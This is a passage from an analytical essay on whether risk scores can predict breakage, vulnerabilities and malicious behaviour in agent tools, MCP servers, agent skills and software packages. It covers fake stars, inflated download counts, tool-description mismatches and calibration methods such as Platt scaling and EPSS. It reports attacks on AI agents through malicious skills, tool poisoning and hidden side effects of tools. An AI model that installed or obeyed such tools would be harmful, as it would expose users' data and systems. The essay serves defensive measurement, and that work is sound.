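The worst side effect would be a vendor holding back a security fix to protect its score. Suppose Larkfield has used its 12 releases by November and then learns of a flaw. A thirteenth release would cost it the $3,000 clearance. Waiting until January carries a 2% chance that attackers use the flaw and cost customers $500,000, an expected loss of $10,000. If Larkfield would bear a tenth of that through lost business, its expected cost of waiting is $1,000, which is less than $3,000, so it waits.

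Apple's App Store once discouraged updates, much as a volatility score might. From 2008 until September 2017, the rating shown beside an app covered only the current version, so every update reset it. Apple then let developers keep their ratings when they updated. An Apple executive said developers had previously had to choose whether to "fix some bugs and blow away my ratings" or leave the app alone.

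Leyden (2021), in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, studied popular apps for a year before and a year after the change. Leyden's later summary, *Platform Design Can Stifle Innovation*, reports that developers released about 35% more updates after it. Developers had been holding back bug fixes as well as new features, and those with the most highly rated apps had held back the most. Leyden also found signs that developers had abandoned many of the missing updates instead of saving them for a bigger release. Average ratings and the number of new ratings both rose after the change.

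The parallel isn't exact, because Apple's old rule put a good rating at risk with every update, whereas a volatility score would usually lower a rating a little at a time. Leyden's bug-fix category also includes performance improvements and compatibility work, so it's unclear how many security fixes were delayed. Apple changed the rule on the day it released a new version of its operating system. A new version also gives developers a reason to update, although the increase in updates lasted.

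A score could avoid some of this by not counting security fixes. Vendors would then be tempted to label every release a security fix, so the exemption should require a published advisory that describes the flaw. Few vendors would invent a flaw in their own product to keep one release from counting.

### Evidence from stars and downloads

The best evidence of manipulation concerns popularity counts, which are more visible than change histories and already influence buyers. GitHub users can star a project, and many developers consider the number of stars when choosing software. Hao He and colleagues built a tool that detects fake stars by looking for accounts that star one project and then become inactive, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly star the same projects within 30 days.

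Between July 2019 and December 2024, the tool found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. He and colleagues left out projects that had received only a few fake stars, perhaps given as camouflage, and counted 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns, involving 301,000 accounts. At the peak in July 2024, 16.66% of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign.

These are suspicions, and He and colleagues say their evidence isn't enough to justify punishing anyone. Two checks support the overall picture. The tool found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign, and 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

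Fake stars did little to help legitimate projects attract real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association turned slightly negative. But 84% of the projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, and many appear to have been malware posing as pirated software or game cheats. An attacker who needs victims within a week has no reason to care about the project's reputation three months later.

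Similar manipulation happens in agent marketplaces. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* (OpenClaw's earlier name) reports that a security researcher inflated the download count of his own harmless test skill to more than 4,000. The skill rose to the top of the rankings, and developers in seven countries downloaded it. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes another flaw that let outsiders raise any skill's download count without limit. The attackers behind the 1,184 malicious skills also inflated the skills' downloads and ratings.

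Attackers adapted to scanning too. After ClawHub began checking skills for malware, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* found 40 skills that contained no malicious code but sent users to a harmful website. Moving changes into hosted code is similar, since it also puts the part that matters outside what the registry checks.

*After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub's rapid growth, found that after accounting for a skill's age, no simple feature such as its size or download count reliably predicted whether it would stay listed. Staying listed isn't a measure of safety, because harmless skills can disappear too.

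### A calm description can hide a changed tool

Counting description edits misses any change a vendor makes to a tool without editing its description. Two 2026 studies show how often tool descriptions don't match the code.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They asked a language model to confirm that each description matched the code, then asked it to look for a mismatch, and had it settle any disagreement between the two answers. On 400 description-code pairs checked by hand, 96% of the mismatches the model reported were real, and it found 97% of the real ones.

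It found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. About a quarter of the mismatches were undisclosed side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order directly. A further 2,170 tools had no description, so their vendors had nothing to edit.

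*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with documents such as their README files. In about 13% of servers, less than 80% of what the code did matched the documentation. The documentation for one trading service's server didn't mention that it could submit and cancel orders. Li and colleagues didn't count features that were documented but missing from the code, which was the most common kind of mismatch in the other study, so the two percentages measure different things.

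Popularity did not guarantee accurate documentation. Of the servers with fewer than 10 stars, 53% fully matched their documentation, compared with 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars, although the second group had only 86 servers.

Neither study compared successive versions, so they don't show how many mismatches began when a vendor changed the code but not the text. Shi and colleagues list outdated documentation as one of several likely causes. Whatever the cause, a vendor has to edit the text or the code to fix a mismatch, and a volatility score would count either edit against the vendor.

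### Which signals hold up better?

Some responses to a score would make tools safer. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes improvement, which changes features that cause the outcome, from gaming, which changes features that don't. If Larkfield stops renaming parameters, fewer agents' calls will fail, whatever its motive. Shipping the same ten edits in one release would only reduce the number of releases.

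Making fewer edits is an improvement only if edits cause defects, and the studies of ordinary software left that question open. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) analyses cases where people really improve in response to a score, but assumes that the link between features and outcomes stays the same as they respond. That assumption is plausible for breakage but implausible for takeovers, because releasing less often doesn't make a password harder to steal.

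A buyer can therefore choose signals whose cheapest improvement is one the buyer wants:

| Signal | Who records it | Cheapest way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | Vendor | Bundle them |
| Incompatible changes to tool definitions | Buyer, from saved copies | Make fewer of them |
| Failed calls | Buyer's own logs | Keep the service working |
| Match between description and code | Anyone who can read the code | Correct the description |
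| Days from a public advisory to a fix | Advisory database and registry | Fix sooner, or avoid publishing an advisory |

The last row shows that a signal can be open to gaming even when someone other than the vendor records it. Download counts were also vulnerable, since ClawHub kept them itself but failed to protect them. He et al. suggest giving more weight to stars from active accounts or from developers who actually use the software. The fake accounts they studied rarely opened issues or proposed code, which takes more work than clicking a star.

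Keeping the formula secret would make gaming harder, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a scorer that reveals truthful but incomplete information about its rule. In the paper's model, this can help qualified candidates pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same. A buyer might tell vendors that incompatible changes count against them and prompt security fixes don't, but keep the weights and cutoffs private.

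## How common are the events a score must predict?

Even if no vendor games a score, it can fail because the event it predicts is rare. Breaking changes are common enough in agent tools for a moderately accurate score to help a buyer. In the most careful counts, about one tool in a thousand is malicious, and at that rate an equally accurate score would be wrong about nearly every vendor it flagged.

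Scoring vendors requires knowing what share of them have an event in a given year. The main studies of 2025 and 2026 instead count servers, packages or skills, and most count how many were bad at one moment. None gives a rate per vendor per year.

The share of vendors that are bad at one moment, called the prevalence, can differ a lot from the yearly rate. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found that fixing a reported flaw took 37 days on average. If 5% of vendors had one reported flaw a year and fixed it that fast, only about 0.5% would have a known, unfixed flaw on any given day. Flaws that nobody finds for years push the prevalence above the yearly rate.

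### Breaking changes

Kraishan gives the best figure for breakage, finding that 15.7% of multi-version servers had withdrawn a package or a service address by August 2026. Packages accounted for slightly more of these cases than addresses. Across all 21,643 servers the figure is 6.4%, but most of them had published only once and so had nothing to withdraw.

Neither figure is a yearly rate, because servers joined the registry at different times. A withdrawal doesn't always break an agent, since a buyer with a saved copy of a package can keep running it. But counting withdrawals misses changes to the tools themselves, which were common in the frequently updated packages that Liu and colleagues studied. A breakage rate of 10% a year seems plausible for vendors that update their tools, though this is a rough guess.

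### Vulnerabilities in MCP servers

Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers from records up to February 2026, 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from issue reports in 100 popular GitHub projects. The share of servers affected is unclear. Dividing 45 by the 100 projects gives 45%, but the database also covers servers outside those projects. Dividing by the 21,643 servers in the official registry gives 0.2%, but nobody has examined most of those servers closely.

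The count depends on how researchers filter the records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which also describes a February 2026 snapshot, kept 24 of 119 records, while Shi, Fu and colleagues kept 35 of 116. Both teams had to discard unrelated records because "MCP" is an ambiguous abbreviation. The smaller set even includes flaws in clients and developer kits, which the larger set leaves out.

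Studies that examine the servers themselves do have a denominator. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, scanned the code of servers listed in four public registries in mid-2025 and flagged 833. They checked 41 of these by hand and confirmed 37. *Exposed by Design* reports 68 confirmed vulnerabilities from tests on 414 live servers in July 2026. If no server had more than one, 16% were vulnerable.

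| Study | Servers examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Code from four registries | Unsafe code, found by a scanner | 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the registry |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the official registry | High-severity pattern, corrected for false alarms | 7.6% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 servers open to the internet | Flaw confirmed by testing | At most 16% |
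| *Exposed by Design* | The same 414 | No OAuth, a standard way of controlling access | 91.8% |

The definition of a vulnerability explains the largest gap. A missing OAuth login may be harmless on a server that only returns public data, and some of the 414 servers used other protection, such as access keys.

Kraishan's scanner reported about six times as much command injection (a flaw that lets an attacker run commands) as the hand-checked sample supported. Kraishan suggests that such errors may explain some of the differences between published rates, including the 7.2% rate that Hasan and colleagues found earlier among 1,899 open-source servers.

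The share of servers flagged also depends on which kinds of servers are scanned. In Kraishan's data, the scanner flagged 44% of servers that used an outdated connection method but only 9% of those without a hosted service. The overall rate would be higher in a study with a larger share of the first kind, even with the same scanner.

Live tests and code scans can also give different results for the same threat. The automated tests in *Exposed by Design* flagged 47 of the 414 servers for tool poisoning, while Kraishan's scanner flagged none of 14,353. The live tests also looked for tool definitions that changed between calls, which a scan of stored code can't detect. But the error rate of the automated tests is unknown, so the true figure could be much lower than 47.

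### Malicious packages and skills

On PyPI, roughly one package in a thousand is malicious. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 91,949 packages collected over 37 days and found 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about 92 in total.

The rate for brand-new packages is much higher. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) covers 8,249 packages that first appeared on PyPI during three months. PyPI confirmed 219 of them (2.7%) as malicious. The larger collection probably includes many updates to established packages, which would explain its lower rate.

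Yearly totals are similar. Open Source For You's *Npm Leads Open Source Security Crisis While Malware And Secret Leaks Climb* reports that the security company ReversingLabs detected 891 malicious PyPI packages in 2025, down from 1,575 in 2024. *CHASE* (2026) puts the PyPI catalogue at nearly 640,000 packages, so the 2025 detections equal about 0.14% of it.

The share on npm seems to be higher. ReversingLabs counted more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025 and attributed 90% of the activity to npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the 2.1 million npm packages that Zahan and Williams started from.

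One attack, Shai-hulud, compromised more than 1,000 npm packages in 2025, or about 0.05% of the same total. Of these figures, this is the closest to a yearly takeover rate, and the true rate must be higher because there were other attacks. These studies contain no comparable figure for vendors that started out honest and later betrayed their users.

For agent skills, the two studies that confirmed cases individually give similar rates:

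- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. Their scan flagged 4,287, which they ran in isolation with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total.
- Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces. They reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious, or 0.1% of the total.

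*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the network company Cisco, which reported more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the registry at the time. ClawHub grew quickly, so the same 800 would have been about 4% of the 18,412 skills it offered on 9 March.

Marketplace scanners flag even more. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that they classified 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as malicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. After comparing 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub projects they came from, Holzbauer and colleagues found only 15 that still looked suspicious.

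Many of the flagged skills may be powerful rather than malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that a harmless skill can still be risky if it has too much access. A buyer might reasonably avoid such a skill even though its vendor isn't an attacker.

### What rarity does to a score

Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r, and the false positive rate f, which is the share of good vendors that the score flags.

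precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a score has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a buyer applies it to 10,000 vendors:

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad vendors | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bad vendors flagged | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| Good vendors flagged | 500 | 495 | 450 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 14% | 64% |
| Share of unflagged vendors that are bad | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

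At a base rate of 10%, which is plausible for breakage, nearly two in three flagged vendors are bad. At 0.1%, roughly the rate for malicious packages and skills, the buyer has to review about 508 flagged vendors to find eight bad ones. If each review costs $2,000, finding each bad vendor costs about $127,000.

To reach 50% precision at the lower base rate, the score could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 good vendors, a false positive rate of 0.08%. Detectors that read a package's code can get close to this rate. Montaruli and colleagues tuned their detector for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it flagged 2.48 malicious packages and 2.18 harmless ones a day, a precision of 53%. They also note that PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives.

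Change history is far less precise than that. Even if every malicious server had changed silently, flagging the 40.6% of multi-version servers with silent changes in Kraishan's data would give a precision of about 0.25% at a base rate of 0.1%. The 80% recall in the table is also optimistic, since the top 5% of Bharti's ranking included at most 29% of the listed servers that later changed.

False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is only a short delay, such as a waiting period, or when the list of vendors is short. Montaruli and colleagues also monitored 1,596 packages that a multinational software company used. They set the false positive rate at 10%, and the detector raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

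### What a buyer can learn from its own vendors

A buyer with 200 vendors and a yearly incident rate of 1% per vendor should expect about two incidents a year. The chance of a year with none is still about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰), so such a year is weak evidence about how safe the vendors are.

If none of n vendors has had an incident, the rule of three says that the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each vendor has a probability p of an incident, and the incidents are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 200 vendors and no incidents, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

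With 200 vendors, the buyer would need 15 years without an incident, or 3,000 vendor-years, to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If the buyer saw two incidents in one year, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

The rule also assumes that the buyer notices every incident. If the buyer notices only half of them, a year with no recorded incidents is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Incidents may also not be independent, since one compromised package may affect several vendors at once.

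A buyer working alone can measure breakage much more easily than vulnerabilities or attacks. At a yearly rate of 10%, 200 vendors would produce about 20 incidents a year, enough to place the rate between roughly 6% and 15%. For vulnerabilities and attacks, the buyer would have to pool records with other buyers or rely on public reports.

### Why public reports mislead

Most flaws probably never reach a public report. Kraishan's corrected rate implies that about 1,100 of the scanned servers have a serious weakness, while Shi, Fu and colleagues found reported vulnerabilities in 45. The two studies cover different servers and use different definitions, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

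Deliberate attacks can also stay hidden. *CHASE* cites a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and was downloaded 37,100 times. It was on PyPI from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the skills that their scan had flagged but their tests had not confirmed, and judged 1.9% to be missed attacks. If that share holds for the rest, they missed about 78 malicious skills and the true rate is closer to 0.24%. Of the reviewed skills, 93.2% contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test, so their behaviour is unknown.

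Other reports are delayed deliberately. *Exposed by Design* covers 68 vulnerabilities, 49 of which were still confidential when the paper came out, under a 90-day embargo that gives maintainers time to fix them. A buyer who built labels from public advisories at that point would have found only 19. Jimenez and colleagues showed how much such gaps weaken a model that predicts vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

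People also look harder for flaws in popular tools. Shi, Fu and colleagues searched for issue reports only in their 100 projects, chosen from search results ranked by GitHub stars. A flaw in an obscure server could enter their data only through the national database. Yet most servers are obscure, and the median server in Kraishan's data had one star. A score trained on such reports could learn to treat popularity as a sign of risk.

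Advisory counts also depend on what a database covers and reviews, which changes over time. *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub's malware advisories long covered only npm, until the company added data on other catalogues. Labels from the earlier period would make PyPI vendors look safer than they were. GitHub also published 4,101 reviewed vulnerability advisories in 2025, the fewest since 2021. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* attributes this to fewer old cases under review, so the drop isn't evidence that software became safer.

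One campaign can count as thousands of events. The software company Sonatype counted more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, about 45 times ReversingLabs' total, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*. A single account published more than 150,000 malicious packages within days. *eDySec* (2026) notes that PyPI receives more than 500 malware reports a month, or 6,000 a year, but several people may report the same package.

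One attacker was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A score that recognised only that attacker's habits would have a recall of 54% on their data and miss every other attacker. Counting each publisher once would correct most of this skew, but attackers can use several accounts. *Technical Report* (2026), which documents 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counts copies of the same skill under different authors separately.

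## How would a score be calibrated and tested?

The designer of a vendor score would have to adjust its probabilities to match known outcomes, then test it on incidents that happen after the forecasts. No such test exists yet for agent tools. The closest working example is a model that forecasts which software flaws attackers will exploit, and its published calibration is good. Commercial security ratings of companies are closer in subject, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the firms that sell them or from studies that use those firms' data.

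AUC depends only on how a score ranks vendors, so a score that gives three vendors risks of 1%, 2% and 5% has the same AUC as one that gives them 20%, 40% and 90%. The two scores can still lead a buyer to different decisions. If a $2,000 review would prevent a $50,000 incident, the buyer should review any vendor with a risk above 4% (2,000 / 50,000), which means one review under the first score and three under the second.

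### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the usual way to check whether forecast probabilities are right. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Each bin becomes a point, with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its vendors that turned out bad on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal, and points below it mean the score overstates the risk.

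Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between forecast and outcome, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. The invented High, Medium and Low score at the start has an ECE of 8.5 percentage points. A score that gives every vendor the base rate has an ECE of zero but is useless for choosing between them.

The Brier score also rewards separating good vendors from bad ones. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

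Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for vendor i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, but when the event is rare, the score can be low even if every vendor gets the same forecast. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vendors are bad and the forecast is always 1%. Each bad vendor adds 0.99², or 0.9801, and each good one adds 0.01², or 0.0001. The total is 9.9, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0099.

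The Brier skill score therefore compares a forecast with that simple rule:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of always forecasting the base rate)

| Forecast for 1,000 vendors, 10 of them bad | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.0100 | −0.01 |
| 12% for 50 vendors, 6 of them bad, and 0.42% for the rest | 0.0093 | 0.06 |
| 50% for the same 50 vendors and 0.42% for the rest | 0.0165 | −0.66 |

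The third forecast would be quite useful because it puts six of the ten bad vendors in a group of 50, yet it barely improves the Brier score. The fourth ranks the vendors in the same order, but its Brier score is much worse than that of a forecast that gives every vendor a 1% risk.

### Correcting the probabilities

Platt scaling corrects forecasts by fitting a curve to known outcomes:

1. Set aside some vendors with known outcomes that the model didn't train on.
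2. Turn each raw forecast p into log odds, q = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Find the values of α and β that make 1 / (1 + e^−(αq + β)) fit the outcomes best.
4. Apply that formula to every new forecast.

With α = 0.8 and β = −2, for example, a raw 10% becomes 2.3%, 50% becomes 12% and 90% becomes 44%. The vendors keep the same order as long as α is positive. A simpler version, temperature scaling, fixes β at 0. It can make forecasts more or less extreme, but a raw 50% stays at 50%.

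Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the raw score rises:

1. Sort the set-aside vendors from the lowest raw score to the highest.
2. Give each one its outcome, 0 or 1, as a first estimate.
3. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average.
4. Repeat until the estimates never fall.

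Suppose eight vendors, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means an incident. Isotonic regression merges the third, fourth and fifth at 33%, and the sixth and seventh at 50%. The first two stay at 0% and the last at 100%, though that 100% is based on a single vendor. With few incidents, Platt scaling is usually safer because it estimates only two numbers.

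Both methods assume that new vendors resemble the ones set aside. If only the base rate differs, the designer can correct for it directly by working in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

Suppose a model trained on vendors with a 10% base rate gives a vendor a 30% risk, but the base rate among the buyer's vendors is 1%. The model's odds for this vendor are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.429. The base-rate odds are 0.1111 in the training data and 0.0101 among the buyer's vendors, so the correction divides the model's odds by 11. The corrected odds are 0.039, a probability of about 3.8%, which is just below the 4% at which a review pays for itself.

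The correction works only if bad vendors look the same in both groups and good vendors do too. It would fail if the lower rate came from poor reporting, as with Quillon, the invented vendor that fixes its faults quietly.

Wrong labels also make a score inaccurate, and a calibration check against those same labels won't reveal the error. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013) reports a manual check of more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. Of the reports labeled as bugs, 33.8% were about something else, such as a new feature, and 39% of the files marked defective had never had a bug. If 39% of positive vendor labels were also wrong, a score of 10% that was perfectly calibrated to those labels would mean a real risk of about 6%.

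### Calibration in defect prediction

Studies of defect prediction often use a model's probabilities without checking their calibration. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) measures the calibration of three models that score individual code changes. DeepJIT and CodeBERT4JIT are neural networks, while LApredict is a logistic regression based mainly on the number of lines added. The data came from the open-source projects OpenStack, where 13% of changes were defective, and Qt, where 8% were. The table gives the ECE on the test data, in percentage points.

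| Model | Project | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT | OpenStack | 35 | 2 | 36 |
| DeepJIT | Qt | 33 | 2 | 34 |
| CodeBERT4JIT | OpenStack | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| CodeBERT4JIT | Qt | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| LApredict | OpenStack | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| LApredict | Qt | 3 | 3 | 2 |

DeepJIT's probabilities were generally much too high. Temperature scaling can't shift them all downwards, which is probably why it didn't help. Platt scaling fixed most of the error, but it pushed nearly all the probabilities for defective changes below 50%. Shahini and colleagues see this as a complication because the usual 50% cutoff would then flag almost nothing. But most well-calibrated probabilities for a rare event are below 50%, and the buyer should set the cutoff based on its costs.

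A model with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still miss most defective changes, as LApredict did on Qt. About 96% of its forecasts were below 50%, and at that cutoff it found only 2.4% of the defective changes. Its AUC was 0.74, so its ranking of changes was still somewhat informative. One bin had a 99-point gap between forecast and outcome, but it held so few cases that it barely affected the ECE.

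### A working forecast of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes closest to what a vendor score would need to be. It is a free public service from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Every day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each publicly listed vulnerability in the next 30 days.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). The first version forecast exploitation over a year, but users found this impractical because they decide what to fix one update cycle at a time. Version 3 used 1,477 inputs, including published attack code, social media mentions, the type and age of the flaw, and a marker for each of more than 1,000 software vendors. Its labels came from network sensors run by four organisations,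 which recorded exploitation attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 vulnerabilities over six and a half years.

Jacobs and colleagues trained the final model on data up to 31 October 2022. They then forecast attacks from what was known on 1 December and compared the forecasts with the next 30 days of attacks. The forecasts lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The Brier score was 0.0162, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Almost 8,000 vulnerabilities, or about 4%, were attacked that month. Always forecasting 4% would have scored about 0.040, so the skill score was about 0.6.

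They also compared strategies at equal effort. If a company fixed about 15% of all vulnerabilities, choosing them by EPSS would cover 90.4% of those that attackers targeted that month, compared with 33.5% for CVSS, the standard severity score.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version, the fifth, for release on 15 June 2026. It covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. It scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security, which builds the model, says it refined the calibration but gives no figure for it.

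CERT/CC (2022), a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that version 2 of EPSS defined exploitation too loosely. It counted a vulnerability as exploited when a data supplier's sensor recognised an attack pattern, and only about 10% of listed vulnerabilities had a pattern to recognise. A vendor score trained on public reports would have the same problem, because it would forecast reports rather than incidents. CERT/CC also complained that outsiders couldn't inspect the code or data, and advised organisations to check whether EPSS works in their own networks.

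In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, Mell and Spring (2025) say that EPSS leaves out past exploitation and so gives scores that are too low to flaws attackers have already used. Version 3 did take some account of past exploitation, since its inputs included a US government catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Mell and Spring recommend against using EPSS alone and propose taking the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, an estimate of the chance of past exploitation, and 100% for anything on a list of known exploited flaws. A buyer could likewise overrule a vendor's score after a confirmed incident.

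Other critics say EPSS reacts too late. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) checked it against the same government catalogue. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 19.9% of the vulnerabilities exploited later ever had a score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score before they were exploited. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* studied 22 vulnerabilities added to the catalogue between October 2025 and March 2026. The median movement in their scores was 121 times larger after listing than before.

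Some exploited flaws will have had low scores even if the probabilities are right. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% risk, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, all with low scores. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* makes this point and argues that only a large set of forecasts can show whether they are accurate.

But the critics have a point about first attacks. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 vulnerabilities in December 2022 and only 12,243 in the whole six and a half years, so most of December's targets had probably been attacked before. Forecasting that attacks will continue is easier than forecasting the first one. A test of a vendor score should therefore report first and repeat incidents separately.

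### Do security ratings of companies predict breaches?

Ratings firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard score companies from the outside, using signs such as outdated software and open network ports. The scores correlate with later trouble, though the evidence has limits.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested Bitsight's ratings against its own clients' insurance claims. Its paper, *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, covers about 12,000 organisations from 2018 to 2021, or almost 16,000 company-years. The incident rate was 2.35% a year, which implies about 375 incidents. The study used each company's rating at the start of the year, so it tested whether ratings predicted later incidents.

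| Bitsight rating | Risk of an incident, compared with 750 or more |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

The safest group's rate must have been below the 2.35% average, so the worst group's rate was below about 11%, and at least 89 of every 100 companies in that group had no incident in a given year. The study compares the groups without adjusting for company size, and larger companies may have both lower ratings and more claims.

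It isn't clear who paid for this study. Bitsight supplied the ratings, but Marsh McLennan did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to the claims. Bitsight also reports an in-house study of 27,458 companies and 2,671 breaches, in which companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher.

SecurityScorecard's evidence is weaker. The company used machine learning to set the weights in its score so that the total matched past breaches as closely as possible (SecurityScorecard, 2024). Its *Applying AI Driven Methodologies to Generate More Meaningful Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024) reports that companies graded F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those graded A. That ratio is too high if the company tested the weights on the same breaches it used to set them.

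Some of the research measures botnet infections rather than breaches. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used Bitsight data on nearly 37,000 organisations and found links between externally visible signs of poor security and infections by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Campanelli presents the paper as evidence about breaches in *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, a post on Bitsight's website, and identifies Jacobs as a former Bitsight data scientist.

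Ratings firms also disagree about the same companies. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, compared several firms' reports and found that the scores were similar but did not fully converge. Two well-calibrated scores can differ for the same company if they use different evidence, but a buyer still has to decide which to act on.

Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, estimated breach risk from the technologies visible on a company's website, data available for millions of small firms. The three, one of whom works for a risk analytics company, report high accuracy. They also report that ransomware victims differ from victims of other breaches, so a vendor score would need separate tests for each outcome.

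### A validation study for vendor scores

The tester should write down what the score predicts before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering definition afterwards. For two of the possible outcomes, the definitions might be:

| | Breakage | Serious vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One vendor on the first day of a month | The same |
| Outcome | A tool or parameter disappears or changes incompatibly | A public advisory rated high or critical |
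| Evidence | Saved tool definitions | Advisory databases |
| Horizon | 90 days | 12 months |
| Extra wait for late reports | None | 6 months |

On the first day of each month, the tester saves a forecast for every vendor, along with the data used to make it, and never revises either. Reconstructing old forecasts later is quicker but less reliable. *Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares EPSS with severity scores as they stood at the time, had to correct its reconstructed history. For six vulnerabilities, the reconstructed severity data differed from current records, and there was no record of when the change had happened.

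Each model can train only on outcomes known on the day of the forecast, and a vendor doesn't count as safe until its horizon has passed. With a 12-month horizon and a further 6-month wait, a model trained in July 2027 could use vendors' data only up to January 2026. In the study by Jimenez and colleagues, vulnerability models looked much better than they were because they were trained on outcomes that would not yet have been known.

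The tester should also keep a fifth of the vendors out of training, to check whether the score works on new vendors. Servers that share an owner or a web domain have to stay on the same side of this split. Otherwise, a vendor in the test set could also appear in the training data under another server's name.

Results should be reported separately for vendors listed for under three months, for three to twelve months, and for longer. An overall average could hide the fact that a score works only for established vendors, and in Bharti's re-audit test, many of the servers that changed were new.

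The score then has to beat simple alternatives:

- reviewing vendors at random;
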